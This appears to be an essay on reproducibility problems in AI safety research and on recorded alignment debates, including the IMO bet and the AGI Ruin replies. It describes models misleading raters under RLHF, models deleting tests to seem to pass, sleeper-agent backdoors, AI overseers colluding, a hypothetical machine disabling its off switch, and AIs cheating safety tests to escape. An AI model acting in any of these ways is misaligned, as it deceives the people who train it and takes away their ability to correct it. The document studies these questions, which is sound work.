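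The 2023 reconstruction failed to reproduce OpenAI's early summarisation results, and a single attempt took almost four days at $31 an hour. The 2024 team did better. It used a different family of models and one learning rate throughout, and larger models still produced better summaries, so that finding held under some reasonable changes. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. But in two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred the model's summaries less than 20 per cent of the time even though the reward was higher than in other runs, so the reward didn't reveal that these runs had gone wrong.

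These details are not tacit in the strict sense, because each can be stated in a line or two. But both teams found them by reading OpenAI's code. With only the papers, they would have seen a model that rambled or a KL that spiked, without being able to tell whether the method or their own work was at fault.

### How do you remove part of a network?

In mechanistic interpretability, a choice that looks like a detail can change the finding. Researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. GPT-2 uses the most studied circuit to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains. For this circuit, performance is how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. Kevin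 Wang's team, which found the circuit, reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried other reasonable ways to disable the rest of the network. Replacing only the signals that pass along particular connections gave higher scores than replacing the output of whole components. Using activity from one other prompt as the replacement gave lower scores than using an average over many prompts. The replacement can also be made at every word or only where the circuit's description allows it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 per cent and others gave scores below zero. Wang's team had described its circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing components. In the test that best fits the description, the median score was well over 100 per cent, which means that the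 circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model gives the right name a 4-point lead on one prompt and a 1-point lead on another, and the circuit gives it a 2-point lead on both. Averaging the leads before dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. Wang's team averaged the leads first. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activity. In a forum post with the same title as their paper, Miller and colleagues say that about four prompts are enough to get the published 87 per cent.

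For some of these choices, one method is right and the others are mistakes. Miller and colleagues agree, for example, that a circuit described as connections needs a test that cuts connections. But they also found two right answers in tiny networks compiled from known programs, where the true circuit should be clear. One connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every prompt. It belongs to the circuit if the test replaces its signal with zeros, which breaks the network, but not if the test substitutes the signal from another prompt, which changes nothing. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic methods failed to recover the true circuit, but it defined that circuit using zeros, while the methods used signals from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

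One piece of advice is to describe a circuit study's procedure precisely, which takes a paragraph. This would let readers see which question the team had asked, but it wouldn't make the circuits stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 random resamples of the same data and reran the circuit search on each. The circuits often differed a great deal, both in GPT-2 and in two versions of the newer Llama 3.2. Fast approximations of each connection's importance made the variation worse, but importance varied widely from prompt to prompt even when they computed it exactly.

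Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, pushed this further with 15,840 combinations of published settings, all on GPT-2 and the task with the two names. About half produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short standard statement of how big it was and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen analysts would have made different statements 73 per cent of the time, and half of all pairs of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections or less. The 73 per cent is a little unfair, since analysts partly choose a circuit's size themselves. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent, against 38 per cent for random circuits. So the searches do find something, but analysts with equally defensible settings would still quite often disagree about where it is. (One of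 the seven search methods in the software, which Miller's team had released, crashed every time on the standard task, so even rerunning isn't guaranteed.)

Some of these reproduction problems may be fixable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a search method that finds more consistent circuits when the data changes. It also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits. If so, researchers who pool the templates are averaging over several mechanisms.

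Two teams independently re-examined a 2024 paper on how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. Dotsinski et al. (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that the paper's intervention on particular attention heads (components that move information between words) didn't work for subjects that were rare in the original dataset. Its effect also varied with the model and the form of the prompt. Some prompts had skewed the results because the subject's name contained the right answer. Wiegman et al. (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, think the same heads regulate copying from the prompt, whereas the original paper said they recall facts.

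### "Name and shame, please?"

A student complained on LessWrong that he and his colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received AI safety papers. He had found one of them mostly false, although it had more than 100 karma (the site's score from readers' votes). He said its good statistics depended on a very specific evaluation. He thought a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team costing about $200,000 a year could check most of the important ones.

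Readers asked for names. He declined because he thought it wrong to name a paper without a full explanation, which would take about ten more hours. One reader replied that without examples the post was indistinguishable from noise. That is harsh but mostly fair, since nobody could check the complaint and the researchers he had in mind couldn't answer it. Another reader offered him $500 to replicate the paper properly, and others talked of giving $50,000 or $100,000 to an organisation that did this work.

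The most useful reply separated papers that are misleading or false from those that are "kinda fragile and fiddly" but basically right, where a replicator needs tacit knowledge or a few missing details. The person who wrote it worried that a replication team would confuse the two, and asked whether the student had emailed the researchers. The student hadn't, but he answered that a fragile paper becomes misleading if it claims more than its setup supports. He gave the example of computer security papers that claimed to have good ways of finding bugs, but whose results depended on the random seed and on how people counted bugs. He seems right, because if a method only works with knowledge that isn't in the paper, a paper that presents it as generally useful is wrong about that, even if the experiment was honest.

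In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong. Their subjects had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, part of the ICLR 2026 blog track. They concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit, and that these bugs might explain much of the result. They examined three setups, two with reading-comprehension questions and one with programming tasks, then corrected and reran one of them and found no evidence for the original claim. They didn't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

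Rerunning this code would have reproduced the result, bugs included, but someone who rebuilt the method correctly from the paper would probably have failed to reproduce it and might have blamed themselves. The replicators compared the code with the paper, which took them far longer than the student's 25 hours, though his estimate covered only setting up a paper's code and getting a sense of how solid it was. People still disagree about whether the setup was realistic. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the replication, Wen maintains that it was, but the commenter wasn't persuaded.

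The student later sought funding for a replication team. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, his plan for the team, is milder than the complaint and predicts that most papers will hold up with at most two very small problems. It compares hunting for bad papers to hunting for haunted houses, because people who look for a ghost story will find one. The team would first build each method from scratch exactly as the paper describes it, then look for weak baselines, effects limited to one model, and limitations that appear only in the code. If the team and the original researchers couldn't agree, the team would publish the researchers' comment alongside its report.

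A commenter on the plan asked for one recent case where an early replication would have saved other researchers much effort. Another suspected that AI companies already replicate the findings they want to use. The student doubted this, but pointed out that if they do, nobody outside learns the result. Such checks would then be another kind of unwritten knowledge. In the summer of 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship for replicating safety papers. Early on, it confirmed that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, a newer and much more capable model.

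### When outsiders can't have the model

The "sleeper agents" paper found that hidden bad behaviour in a model sometimes survived safety training. Many follow-up experiments haven't found this, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion who had worked on the paper didn't fully understand why. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the original models were never released. Insiders can reproduce earlier work more easily. In 2025, for example, Anthropic rebuilt a model from one of its own earlier studies, which had been trained to exploit the biases of reward models, by repeating the same three stages of training.

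In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers and asked whether a reader could verify them using what the developer had released alongside each document. By Chaudhury's own criteria, a reader could directly verify 21 per cent of the claims. These documents matter because governments and customers often have little other information. *Reproducibility* adds that fast publication and weak standards leave policymakers unsure which risks to prioritise.

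Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) say in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that researchers in most of machine learning must disclose more when a claim matters more, while claims that a powerful model is safe come with the least evidence. They call this an "evidential inversion". They ranked claims by importance and reproducibility using judgement rather than measurement, but METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions fits their ranking.

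They want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, to make researchers list every such safety claim in a paper, say which version of the model they tested and how, and choose one of three levels of disclosure. Public disclosure, the default, means releasing enough for anyone to rerun the test. If that would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven academics and government experts would examine the material and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. If even the panel can't see the material, the researchers could still mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The list would be introduced first, and the panel would start a year later with at most five papers.

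Some critics object that certain tests are too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine secrets without releasing them, which shows that secrecy and publication aren't the only options. But panels can leak or grow too close to the companies, since few people are qualified and many have worked with the laboratories. The proposed safeguards are fixed terms, access logs and a rule that members step aside if they have worked with a company in the past five years. That rule would shrink an already small pool. Others object that a test can be perfectly reproducible and still not predict how a model behaves in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers would have to state this gap openly, which is an improvement but doesn't close it.

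The hardest objection to answer is that AI companies don't need NeurIPS. They can announce in their own reports that a model is safe, and stricter rules would give them another reason to do so. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that the standard is meant only for claims whose authors seek it. This reply more or less concedes the point, because companies justify most releases in documents like those Chaudhury examined, which a conference has no power over.

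A rule that papers must be rerunnable would also have let through the buggy code behind the study of misleading models. Finding such bugs takes someone with the time to rebuild the method and a reason to publish the result. NeurIPS began to provide that reason in 2026, when it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track that accepts confirmations as well as failures. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to studies of papers from leading conferences and journals since 2025, which excludes a company's own safety report.

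## Why are proposals dismissed with objections that are hard to find in writing?

Newcomers to alignment tend to suggest the same few solutions, and experienced researchers tend to reply that someone considered them long ago. A newcomer who asks for the full argument may find that nobody can point to it. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), a LessWrong post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI, such as one that points out problems in another AI's plan. People who know fewer of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until they go away. Wentworth called these proposals bad without explaining why. When a reader asked, another user pointed to Wentworth's "Why Not Just..." posts, but described them as "somewhat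 rough takes on a few of them".

### Everyone answers and nobody writes it up

An expert who hears a familiar proposal over lunch can answer it in a sentence or two. The next person proposes a slightly different version and gets a different answer. After some years the expert has given the whole argument many times in pieces, but has never had to put the pieces in order. Colleagues already know the argument, so none of them asks for a written version.

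In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that people keep asking him why developers don't just use AI for some task that sounds safe. He almost always answers that the task needs dangerous abilities, or that doing it won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Either answer takes ten seconds to give, but defending it means working through the particular task, and the next person will suggest a different one. Yudkowsky had tried and failed several times to write a well-organised list, partly because readers had different reasons for hope and each wanted theirs addressed first.

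Wentworth suggested another reason. Much of the evidence against a proposal comes from experience with similar things, not from a formal experiment. He said this makes the evidence harder to explain, and people mistake that difficulty for uncertainty. He may be right, but an expert with a weak argument could say the same.

### "It will learn to fool you"

Many newcomers propose training an AI on human approval, as RLHF does. The usual short dismissal is that the AI will learn to fool the people who rate it. *AGI Ruin* spreads the steps of the argument behind this objection across about ten of its points.

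A rating measures how good an answer looks to people, which is how good it really is plus the rater's error. Yudkowsky argues that these errors are systematic, so they don't mostly cancel out over many ratings as random errors would, and a model that learns to predict ratings accurately has to learn the errors too. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix faulty code. A real fix is worth 7 and gets a 7. A fix that only hides the fault is worth 2 but gets an 8 because it looks so thorough. Training on these ratings pushes a model towards the real fix while it is too weak to think of the fake one, but towards the fake once it can think of both.

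Even perfect ratings might not train a model to do what people want. A model that does what people want and a model that does what people would approve of behave identically as long as people judge correctly. They behave differently later, on tasks that people can't judge. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky by Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gives a reason to expect the second kind. An AI that understands the world already has a model of people, which it can quickly reuse to predict their judgements. The AI may also learn neither goal. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

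In this argument, the risk becomes catastrophic when the AI is much cleverer than its raters, because it can then get high ratings by deceiving or replacing them. Developers can't safely wait for this to happen and then correct it with a low rating. They have to train the AI in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, they may not get a second attempt.

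### What the short version leaves out

Human fallibility alone doesn't make the rest of the argument true. Suppose that an answer's true quality, U, and the error in its rating, e, vary independently along bell curves of equal width. An answer rated r points above average is then r/2 points better than average, on average, so searching harder for high ratings still finds better answers. The search ends in disaster only if some outputs are so deceptive that the error outweighs everything else, and if the AI can find them. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman AI to find them, but that is a claim about how badly people can be fooled as well as whether they can be.

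The argument also depends on the raters staying the same while the AI improves. Christiano is most hopeful about a reward that gets smarter in parallel with the AI, for example because other AIs help the raters. He says checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, whereas Yudkowsky thinks people could not check any plan powerful enough to save the world. Christiano also denies that training has to carry over in one big leap, because developers can keep training the AI as it gradually becomes more capable.

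If other AIs help the raters, one AI is overseeing another, which is the other common proposal. Its short dismissal is that the AIs will collude. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants paper clips checking designs by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, and the checker is clever enough to verify the commitment. Christiano replies that overseers don't have to want to do their job. Developers could keep searching until they found an AI that raised compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Yudkowsky would therefore have to show both that the AIs would cooperate and that this kind of selection wouldn't provide a check, and Christiano thinks he slides from one claim to the other. (Christiano added that he might have misunderstood the point.)

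Christiano accepts much of the original objection. He agrees that there is probably no reward we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize, and says that most known training methods seem to stop working beyond questions that people could answer with far more computing power. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how far developers can get before those methods stop working, and how much AI could help them until then. Both accept that "it will learn to fool you", so a newcomer who hears only that objection doesn't learn where they disagree.

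### Forty-three points and a reply

Yudkowsky published his list on 5 June 2022 and called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants", though he thought publishing it was slightly better than publishing nothing. He told readers to look elsewhere if they didn't know two basic ideas: that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off.

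He also complained that nobody else had written such a list, even while he was busy with other things for about five years, and concluded that probably nobody else could. He argued that reading the list can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because such a person could have written it without prompting. He called the ability to notice these problems "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he didn't know how to train in others. If he is right, the objections can be written down, but doing so doesn't teach the tacit skill of finding them.

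Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky, because he thought the list mostly collected points that people had already made and that other researchers had reasonably worked on other things. He cited an Alignment Research Center report on getting a model to reveal what it knows, which he said described at least ten difficulties of the same kind. That weakens Yudkowsky's complaint, but a newcomer with a question about human approval might not have guessed from the report's subject that they should look there.

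Two weeks after Yudkowsky's list came out, Christiano published 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. Yudkowsky had said, for instance, that corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) goes against the nature of goal-directed reasoning, and that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for it. Christiano answered that MIRI's failure was little evidence, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He could make this reply only because Yudkowsky had given a reason for his view. Christiano admitted that he stated most of his own disagreements without argument, and he later retracted part of one.

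In August 2022, eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team rated the arguments one by one in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They largely agreed that developers have no reliable way to measure whether an output is aligned, but were divided over whether people could check a powerful AI's output and whether several AIs would act as one. They often agreed with a statement but not with its implications for risk, and regretted not scoring the two separately. A reader who shared Christiano's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Linkpost Christiano on agreement disagreement with Yudkowsky*, called it "a good articulation of my feelings", so at least some of the disagreement had existed before anyone wrote it down.

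More written collections followed. Two days after Yudkowsky's list, LessWrong had a question-and-answer thread on AGI safety that explicitly allowed dumb questions. Soares explained in a post why he thought various current research proposals neglected the sharp left turn. One reader wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* because they wanted a shorter, better organised version, and *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* cut the case to ten points. Experts who want to dismiss training on human approval can now at least link to a compendium of problems with RLHF from January 2023 or an article on biased human ratings from that November, both of which link to Yudkowsky's list.

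### When is a short answer good enough?

Experts can't write an essay for everyone who has an idea, and most of the ideas are familiar. A reader told Wentworth that researchers may reject proposals because they aren't guaranteed to work, though perhaps no proposal is. Wentworth replied that an objection that seems to describe one unlikely case often shows that the plan will fail as soon as anything unexpected happens, and that something unexpected always happens in a new field. He thought most people should drop an idea that looks unlikely to work, while one or two people examine it more closely.

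This is a sensible way for experts to decide what to do with their own time, but a worse basis for deciding what other people may do. Another commenter, David Manheim, said that applicants who want to work only on one of the ideas Wentworth had listed won't get funding unless they have a really great argument. They can hardly prepare one if they can't read the objections to the idea. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, didn't think the ideas were bad. He called them entire research topics rather than solutions, which would be a reason to ask applicants to narrow their plan rather than replace it.

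Radford Neal raised the possibility that the standard objection is wrong and that progress depends on someone noticing. He thought newcomers would notice the mistake more easily if they read the objection in a paper than if they heard it from a mentor. A spoken objection also reaches only people who happen to talk to the right critic, and Kwa's team at MIRI heard the objection to its work late in the project.

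Wentworth said he gave his trainees little direct feedback so that they wouldn't defer to him. But he spent two days teaching about a dozen of them to predict his objections, and a third day on Yudkowsky's. He wanted them to keep these imaginary critics separate from their own views, and he had some evidence that they did. The researcher Jan Kulveit suspected that too many people in the field had already trained an imaginary Yudkowsky, and that this led them to think in a crude version of his terms.

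If many people repeat one person's objection, it can sound like the view of the whole field. The DeepMind ratings show how misleading that would be, as does Rohin Shah's interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, said there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He finds the arguments suggestive enough to justify working on the problem.

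### The old objections and the new models

An objection can also become outdated, and people are less likely to notice if nobody has written down its assumptions. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by a LessWrong user who isn't an alignment researcher, compared Yudkowsky's list with the AI systems of April 2026. The point about corrigibility had become weaker. AI agents could understand the theoretical reasons for resisting correction, yet they followed new instructions when someone changed them halfway through a task. One commenter expected this to change as systems become more coherent. That is possible, but the objection now depends on a prediction about future systems that is missing from the short version, "corrigibility is unnatural".

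The objection to human approval has held up better. Another commenter pointed out that leading models often optimize for apparent success, so their work looks finished when it isn't, as one would expect from R = U + e. Wen and colleagues' experiment on RLHF would be more direct evidence if its code didn't have bugs.

The later steps of the argument are still unresolved. A third commenter noted that earlier models more often deleted a program's tests to make it seem to pass, so developers have had some success in training such behaviour away. According to the reappraisal, developers only need methods that work from each model to the next, not across one enormous leap. A commenter objected that steady progress in ability needn't mean a steady increase in danger. Several versions in a row could be harmless, and the next, only slightly more capable, could be the first to cheat its way through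 the safety tests and escape.

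## What did recorded debates between senior researchers bring out?

In late 2021, MIRI set up chat channels for several senior alignment researchers and published the logs of their debates almost unedited. Writers of papers tend to skip steps that seem obvious, but this was harder in the debates because opponents asked about steps they didn't accept. Opponents also asked how likely predicted events were, so debaters had to replace phrases like "I'd be surprised" with numbers.

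### Earlier and later debates

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world within weeks or even hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, a 730-page MIRI collection that the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) described on his blog, also includes a transcript of a second debate, held in person in 2011. Late in the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote a post titled "True Sources of Disagreement", and Hanson titled one of his closing posts "What Core Argument?"

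In 2021 Yudkowsky said the language model GPT-3 had proved him more right than he had claimed to be in his debate with Hanson. He said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each subject. But Yudkowsky was judging his own debate, and GPT-3's breadth is only indirect evidence about how fast an AI could improve itself.

A 2019 exchange began with "Don't fear the Terminator", an opinion piece by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that machines would not seek power because they lack the drives that evolution gave people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with an example that *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. A machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off first, and the machine has a button that disables the person. If the person would switch it off with probability q and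 nothing else can go wrong, the machine gets the coffee with probability 1 − q without pressing the button, and with certainty if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy however small q is, even though the machine has no drive to seek power.

A designer could prevent this by attaching a penalty larger than q to the button, but the example can't show whether designers will, in practice, think of every such button in time. A reader of *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* thought LeCun and Russell differed about how to do research. LeCun wanted to tinker, fix problems as they came up and form a theory afterwards, while Russell wanted a theory first.

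*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* calls the exchange historically important but doubts that anyone in it changed their mind much, and warns that it may disorient newcomers. A LessWrong user preserved the exchange in an easily readable form by copying it into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and praised Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, for keeping the discussion going.

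Long interviews draw people out more gently than debates, because an interviewer can ask for a missing step in an argument but usually has no rival position to defend. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan questioned Ngo about his report on AGI safety and his arguments with Yudkowsky. In 2023 LessWrong added a feature for written dialogues, which Thomas Kwa and his teammates used to give their differing accounts of a year at MIRI. More recent debates, such as the one between Sam Marks and Neel Nanda over sparse autoencoders, have often started in the comments on a research post.

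### "This seems like a crux on my end"

Ngo and Yudkowsky began their debate on 5 September 2021, with Nate Soares moderating. They agreed straight away that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looks very difficult. Ngo was more hopeful because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by the time anyone faced that version of the problem. Yudkowsky replied that after the first AGI, only a few groups would have the technology for three months to two years before it spread to people who would destroy the world with it. He argued that one of the first groups therefore had to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent this. His example, which he said was not his real proposal, was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

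Ngo suggested a different act, in which the AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than the nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux for him, and it had taken sixteen minutes to find.

Ngo then asked why such work was so dangerous, since solving an intellectual problem seemed different from trying to change the world. He thought people might build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky replied that solving hard problems means searching for whatever leads to a high-scoring result, and that a search good enough for one kind of problem will work on others. For example, he argued, any system that drives red cars very well could easily learn to drive blue ones.

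In an analogy that MIRI quotes in its summary of the conversations, Soares compared a plan that reliably hits a small, distant target to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and corrects for mirrors in its path. People who try to shut the AI down are like the fog, and people who try to redirect it are like the mirrors. Developers want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except those two.

Under questioning, Yudkowsky also gave exceptions that someone who had only heard him say alignment is extremely difficult would not have guessed. He allowed that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising huge numbers of patterns. He also said that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it was about as clever as a village idiot, though he was more worried about one as clever as Einstein.

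Ngo argued that evolution did very little to prepare human brains for science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be easier to build than one as good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that Ngo would overestimate the difference until he knew what the two abilities had in common. When Ngo asked what that was, Yudkowsky said that he had not had much luck explaining it before, and that some things "defeat my abilities as an explainer".

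The questions had reached something that Yudkowsky couldn't put into words, at least not in that discussion. It may have been tacit knowledge built up over years of thinking about minds, or an intuition that would not have held up if he had spelled it out. Neither Ngo nor anyone reading the log could tell which from his answer.

On 14 September, Ngo argued that if Yudkowsky's abstractions were as deep as Yudkowsky believed, they should predict something new, and asked what expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice) had predicted. Yudkowsky replied that its deep predictions are usually "covered by shallow predictions that people made earlier". According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, Yudkowsky still thought his abstractions applied usefully to real AI systems, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply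 than Yudkowsky believed. They stopped without finding a test that both accepted.

Ngo had spent so much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky that he had mostly not stated his own view. He wrote it up afterwards in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, starting from the observation that AI had beaten challenges such as chess with far less generality than people had expected. He thought narrow systems would likewise become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research. Rohin Shah then summarised the debate for his newsletter. According to MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), he revised the summary after the participants had discussed it, so Yudkowsky saw at least one paraphrase of his position before Shah (2022) published it.

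### Gold by 2025

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology, and that developers would scale it up over the coming decades with steadily growing and fairly predictable effects. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that when somebody found out, the discovery would come as a surprise and the AGI would soon be able to save or destroy the world.

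Much of the argument was about history, such as how big a jump AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had been. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the jump and asked him to picture a graph of chess engines' strength over time. They kept interpreting the same events differently, so they looked for something they could bet on.

Yudkowsky named three things that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years or less before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after humanity had faced the alignment problem. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but it was hard to write terms that would let Yudkowsky collect his winnings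 before the world ended.

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their bet. It is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. A forecasting site gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least 16 per cent. Christiano first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate considerably after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a final estimate of 8 per cent that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and 4 per cent that one would solve the hardest problem. He defined the hardest as usually problem 6, with exceptions for certain mixes of subject.

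Christiano scored the result in bits, which measure how much better one forecast did than another, and no money was at stake. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. By this arithmetic, a reader who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after an AI won gold. Christiano first wrote that readers should do this, but withdrew the claim because neither man had thought about the question very carefully. One commenter would have changed the weights by only about 5 per cent.

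The terms were less exact than they looked. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might include a system built after that year's contest. On the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would have given that version a 10 per cent chance, and that if Yudkowsky meant it, they "just weren't predicting the same event". His detailed rules for conceding required the AI to exist before the contest and finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, with no partial credit. They also barred a company from making a hundred full attempts and reporting the best.

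In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, which the model wrote in ordinary language within the time limit. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the Manifold market resolved in December.

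### What did the medal settle?

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the highest probability he had given for a gold medal was "at least 16 per cent". Christiano's other forecast held up, because problem 6 was the hardest by his definition and no AI solved it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), judged the outcome "not super clear cut" for this reason.

That year's problems also made gold easier to win. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by a coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. AI systems could already solve problems of this kind, so Epoch saw the medal mainly as evidence that they had become more reliable. Christiano had worried beforehand about an easy year. He thought an AI that could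 solve only the more mechanical problems would still win gold in 10 to 20 per cent of years.

He had also written down that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, though by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. This is unusually good practice, because other people can check later whether his beliefs changed as he predicted. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas where many companies compete, since few had invested in proving theorems.

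The bet was about a date, but the underlying disagreement was about whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. Google's systems had scored 28 in 2024, and in July 2026 *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first perfect score by an AI. Someone who believed in gradual progress could see a steady climb in the scores of 28, 35 and 42, while someone who believed in sudden progress could point out that the first gold medal came years earlier than forecasters had expected. After the market resolved, one reader of Christiano's post admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

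This evidence doesn't settle Ngo's disagreement with Yudkowsky either. Ngo expected AIs that prove hard theorems without trying to take over the world, but Yudkowsky had also allowed for some such AIs. OpenAI said its model was a general reasoner rather than a specialist in Olympiad problems, which fits Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Kwa cited the MIRI conversations as an example of people failing to resolve their disagreements. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found them long and hard to read, and recommended a shorter exchange in the comments instead. A more structured attempt in 2023 makes two possible explanations for the failure less convincing, namely that chat was a poor format and that the debaters were too committed to positions they had defended for years.

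The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and two were experts on AI. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

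At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.10 per cent. At the end the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent, and many participants said that the project's arguments weren't the reason for their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, since the organisers found that each group could summarise the other's case well. (One reader noticed an exception. The worried group's first point was that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary left it out.)

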